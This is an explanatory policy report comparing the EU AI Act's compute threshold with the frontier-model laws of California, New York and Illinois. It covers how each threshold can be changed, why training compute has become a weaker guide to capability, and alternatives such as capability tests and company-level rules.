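None of these figures is the number of models the Act covers. Kumar and Manning note that their total includes, for instance, models offered only in China and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. They were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, generally include those that generate images or video from text.

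The forecast suggests that raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would only temporarily reduce the number of models above it. In April 2025, the change would have cut that number from about 30 to two. By the end of 2028, it would cut the median forecast by only about half. According to Maldonado, Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027, so as many models would exceed the new threshold as had exceeded the old one about two years earlier.

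Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A moving threshold fits the Act better than a fixed one, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. However, V3 would still have fallen just below the threshold, which would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4o's compute.

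### How the Commission can change the figure

The European Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a binding measure that changes details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. In a set of questions and answers, it has said that it could adjust the value or introduce additional thresholds.

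The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission must consult experts from every member state, adopt the act and send it to Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block the act within three months, or extend that period by another three, but neither can rewrite it. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

Article 97 sets no minimum time for drafting or consultation. The Commission normally also gives the public four weeks to comment on a draft, so a rough timetable would be:

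| | Drafting and consultation | Objection period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council both waive their objections | 1 month | About 1 month | 2 months |
| Ordinary case | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Parliament or Council asks for more time | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months |

Even the fastest way to change the EU threshold is slower than changing the US Commerce Control List, which BIS can do in a day. But developers would know about a new threshold before it took effect, and elected representatives could stop it.

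Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can also use a delegated act to alter only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would almost certainly be lawful, because Article 51 expressly lets the Commission amend it. The Commission probably could not lawfully replace the test of high-impact capabilities with a test of the developer's revenue, since that would change which risks the law addresses. Exempting European companies would also be legally risky. Parliament, the Council or a single member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul either change.

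Parliament or the Council can also take the power back at any time. Otherwise it lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically for five years unless one of them objects.

The thresholds in the guidelines are much easier to change, because the guidelines do not bind developers. The Commission opened a consultation on them in April 2025 and published the final version less than three months later, on 18 July, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. In between, it changed the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, after deciding that some of the small research models behind its first proposal were unrepresentative.

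### The dispute over raising it

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), who covers EU technology policy for MLex. France is home to Mistral, one of the few European companies that train large general-purpose models. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief the member states on an update that September. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

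The update had still not come by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and governments had urged one but the Commission had not committed to it. The article called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for companies.

Article 51 gives the Commission two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. V3 shows that the concern about algorithms is real.

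Under the Act's own definition, the case for raising the threshold is stronger. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to match the best models of late 2026, and its developer should not have to prove this to the Commission. Supervisors also have limited time, and they would have less for each model in a class of 60 than in a class of 15. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using training compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and the EU's system can work this way because the Commission can designate models the filter misses.

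But designation makes up for a higher threshold only if officials use it promptly. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶ and designated nothing, an efficient developer could train a model with three times the compute used for V3, or even twenty times, without notifying anyone. A better reform, which Article 51 already allows, would raise the figure and, in the same delegated act, add benchmarks that trigger notification for models below it.

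The delay has come from the Commission's decision, since the procedure itself would take only months. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in December 2026, Parliament and the Council would have until March 2027 to object, or until June if either asked for more time. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act itself in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was in force about eight months later, by 27 July 2026. The amended Act gives the Commission two further powers to adopt delegated acts, but the threshold in Article 51 is still 10²⁵.

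## The frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European Union's threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold within months, but no agency in the three states can amend the 10²⁶ figure. President Biden introduced that figure as a stopgap in an order he signed in October 2023.

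### Where the figure came from

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined the models it was meant for by what they could do. A "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model also qualified if it could easily be modified to do these things. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

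A company can't tell before training whether a model will fit that description. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- any group of linked machines in one data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

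A data centre of that size would need about 12 days (10⁶ seconds) at full speed to train a model at the general threshold. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

By then legislators had adopted the compute threshold from Biden's order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the thresholds in later American bills to that order, and California's SB 1047 was an early example. The bill's second condition, a training cost above $100 million, was roughly equivalent to the compute threshold. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP model would cost $70 million to $100 million to train.

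SB 1047 would have required developers to include a way to shut a model down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

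Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so the same objection applies. But the rough threshold does less harm in SB 53 because developers' duties under it are light, mainly publishing information.

None of the three states copied Biden's lower threshold for biological models. Their laws cover only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on DNA sequences would fall outside all three laws at any amount of compute, even though each law lists help with biological weapons among its first risks.

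### Three laws with one definition

The table compares California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
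| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new model; report serious incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
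| Further duties of large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
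| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three versions "virtually identical".

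In New York and Illinois, the revenue test also determines which developers can be penalized, because the attorney general can seek a penalty only from a large frontier developer. If a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, it would still have to report incidents, but the penalty provisions would not apply to it. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in March 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

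One difference in wording could matter to companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a Chicago software company fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company isn't a frontier developer in California or New York, where the term means someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. The Illinois definition leaves out those words, so a lawyer could argue that the company has trained a frontier model because the total includes the original run. Illinois legislators probably didn't intend this, and a court would probably interpret the definition to match California's.

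### Who may change the number

| Measure | Who may change the compute figure | Regular review |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Secretary of Commerce | "As needed on a regular basis" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | – |
| California SB 53 | Legislature only | Department of Technology recommends changes yearly, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature only | An office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend changes yearly, from 2028 |
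| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature only | The state emergency management agency may recommend changes yearly, from 2029 |

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. Legislators removed that power, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal among several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Another change raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

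What remains is a yearly review. The Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology, and send its recommendations to the legislature. It has to take account of:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, aligning with a federal definition where that suits the Act's purposes;
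- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them;
- how simple the test is;
- whether outsiders can check the result.

The last three factors favour some kinds of threshold over others. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, which counts in favour of the present test, but outsiders often can't check it as easily as they can check revenue. A test of what a model can do would give developers little advance notice of whether the law covers them, even if it identified dangerous models better.

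The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. A bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028, 50 months after Biden signed his order. Legislatures can move faster when their leaders have already agreed the changes with the governor, as New York's had. New York's legislature replaced its whole definition in 80 days, from 6 January to 27 March 2026, according to the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

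New York's office may also adopt rules to implement the Act. The rules could not contradict a number in the statute, but they might be able to specify how developers should count compute.

### What New York removed

Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) had covered two kinds of model:

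- one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million;
- one made by distillation from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The March 2026 amendments removed both dollar figures and the clause on distillation.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company then trains a student model with 100 billion parameters to imitate the teacher's predictions on 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

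At Clark's prices, the teacher costs $140 million to $200 million and the student $8 million to $12 million.

| Model | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Covered | Covered |
| Student | Covered | Not covered |
| Smaller student, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $2 million to $3 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Another teacher, trained after computing prices fall by two thirds | Not covered, at $47 million to $67 million | Covered |

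The amendments therefore narrowed the Act for distilled models and widened it for large models that become cheaper to train. The company is still a large frontier developer because of its teacher model, but its safety framework no longer has to cover the student model.

The result might differ if the company made the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining what was left. The amended Act counts the original run together with any "material modifications" to an earlier model. If the cutting and retraining count as such a modification, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the smaller model would be covered.

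The old clause covered fewer companies than it seemed to, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled one student model for $10 million had no duties under it. The clause was also hard to apply because it required the student model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher model but gave no test for similarity.

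### Why compute has become a weaker guide

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind describe in a joint essay how this relationship has weakened.

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through hard problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent extra compute. GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so on that guess o1 took at most 4.2 × 10²⁵. The state laws count operations used for reinforcement learning the same as any other training operations, so o1 would still be under half the threshold.

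DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows a similar effect. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

**Computation at the time of use** does not count. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses 41 times as much computing as it would for the answer alone. Access to a web browser or a programming environment can improve its results further without more training.

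Distillation passes much of a large "teacher" model's ability to another model with little compute. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. The state laws don't mention the compute used to train the teacher or to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

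**Better algorithms** halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, according to an estimate in *The role of compute thresholds*. A regulator could correct for this by periodically lowering the threshold. Epoch AI argues that the other changes are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how much each method adds or how the methods interact. A yearly review that only adjusted the threshold would therefore solve just part of the problem.

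### Which models are above the threshold

| Model | Estimated training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Above |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | No published total | Probably below |
| Leading American models of late 2026 | No published totals | Probably above |

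The R1 figure is the total for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, plus 20 percent. The Kimi K2 figure is based on the 32 billion parameters active for each token and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text.

If V4-Pro uses the same share of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token as V3 did, DeepSeek would have needed about 190 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in pre-training, 13 times as many as it used for V3. So V4-Pro is probably below the threshold, although Rong ranks it among the world's ten most capable models.

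The leading American developers publish too little to estimate their models' training compute directly. But the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to 2024. Two more years of growth at that rate, starting from GPT-4o, would give 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore very likely above the threshold, though the smaller versions that developers sell alongside their best models may not be.

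### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this evidence. They want to use compute only as a first filter, and they favor it because a developer can estimate it before training and an auditor can check it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds* adds that the thresholds won't cover small companies and universities by accident, because they can't afford that much compute.

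Developers still benefit from knowing in advance whether a model will pass the compute threshold, though this advantage is smaller than it was. A developer knows the size of its pre-training run when it reserves the chips, but it may extend reinforcement learning for as long as results keep improving. A model planned at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore pass the threshold late in its development.

A large training run is easier to hide from a state government than from the cloud company that bills for the chips. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish a model's training compute, and the basic report on a new model covers matters such as its languages and intended uses. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that file disclosure statements, so outsiders will be able to see which developers accept that the law applies to them.

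The compute filter also needs a second stage. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The states have neither procedure. Their laws do require large developers to assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, so a harmless model above 10²⁶ FLOP should need little further work. But the laws have no way to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

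A better argument for the threshold is that it could provide early warning of dangerous abilities. New abilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so the law will probably cover the first developer to reach a dangerous one. That developer's published assessments could give others time to prepare before models trained with less compute catch up. If algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, an ability that first takes 10²⁷ FLOP will be achievable with 10²⁶ about 30 months later. Distillation can shorten that considerably, and the law will not cover the lower-compute models when they arrive.

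The threshold therefore identifies the companies at the frontier well, but it does not reliably identify every model that can do what frontier models do. California's legislators partly acknowledged this by writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Thresholds based on capability

Biden's order already contained a definition based on capability. The main difficulty with such a definition is that a developer would learn only after training that the law applied, and by then thieves could steal the weights.

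The result also depends on how the test is run. A model may fail a task when limited to a single short answer but succeed when given software tools and a day of reasoning. A regulator would have to specify the tools and the amount of computing allowed, and revise both as products changed. A developer that wanted to stay outside the law would have a reason not to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

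Capability tests work better as an addition to a compute threshold. A state could require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to run a short set of standard tests, and apply the full duties only to models that reach a specified score. This would probably have covered o1, but not R1 or Kimi K2, whose training compute was below the threshold.

### Rules that attach to the company

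Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations instead of individual models, which would avoid arguments about which computing operations count toward a threshold. If a company spent enough on AI development, its duties would cover all its models, including those distilled from other models and those it used only internally.

The state laws apply their revenue test only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would add a test of spending on AI but keep a revenue test, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and had no revenue would not count as large under the bill or the state laws.

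A pure spending test would cover that laboratory. It would also cover a bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection, unless the law were limited to general-purpose models. A spending threshold set for the largest American companies could also miss an efficient newcomer like DeepSeek. The chip time DeepSeek reported for V3 comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour, though that excludes research, salaries and failed experiments.

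### A definition kept by a federal body

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed a federal definition in a draft, the Great American AI Act. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states, according to Maldonado. One part of the draft became a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, define frontier models. The center would consult companies, base the definition on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would account for distillation and reasoning training better than any fixed number, and a single federal definition would keep the states' definitions from diverging.

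But the center would need more than permission to act. In 2018 Congress told Commerce to identify emerging technologies but set no deadline, and the search produced very little on AI. A firm timetable would help, as would a default threshold that stayed in force if the center missed a deadline. The center also reports to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing its evidence. If the center published its criteria and reasons, the definition would be harder to use against a particular company.

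A new federal definition would not automatically change the state laws. California's Department of Technology could recommend adopting it, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to change the threshold that determines who must report. For incident reports, however, California lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's reporting procedure.

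The FRONTIER Act would override the three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, points out that this override does not depend on the new federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules and left the override in place, frontier developers would have neither state nor federal transparency duties.
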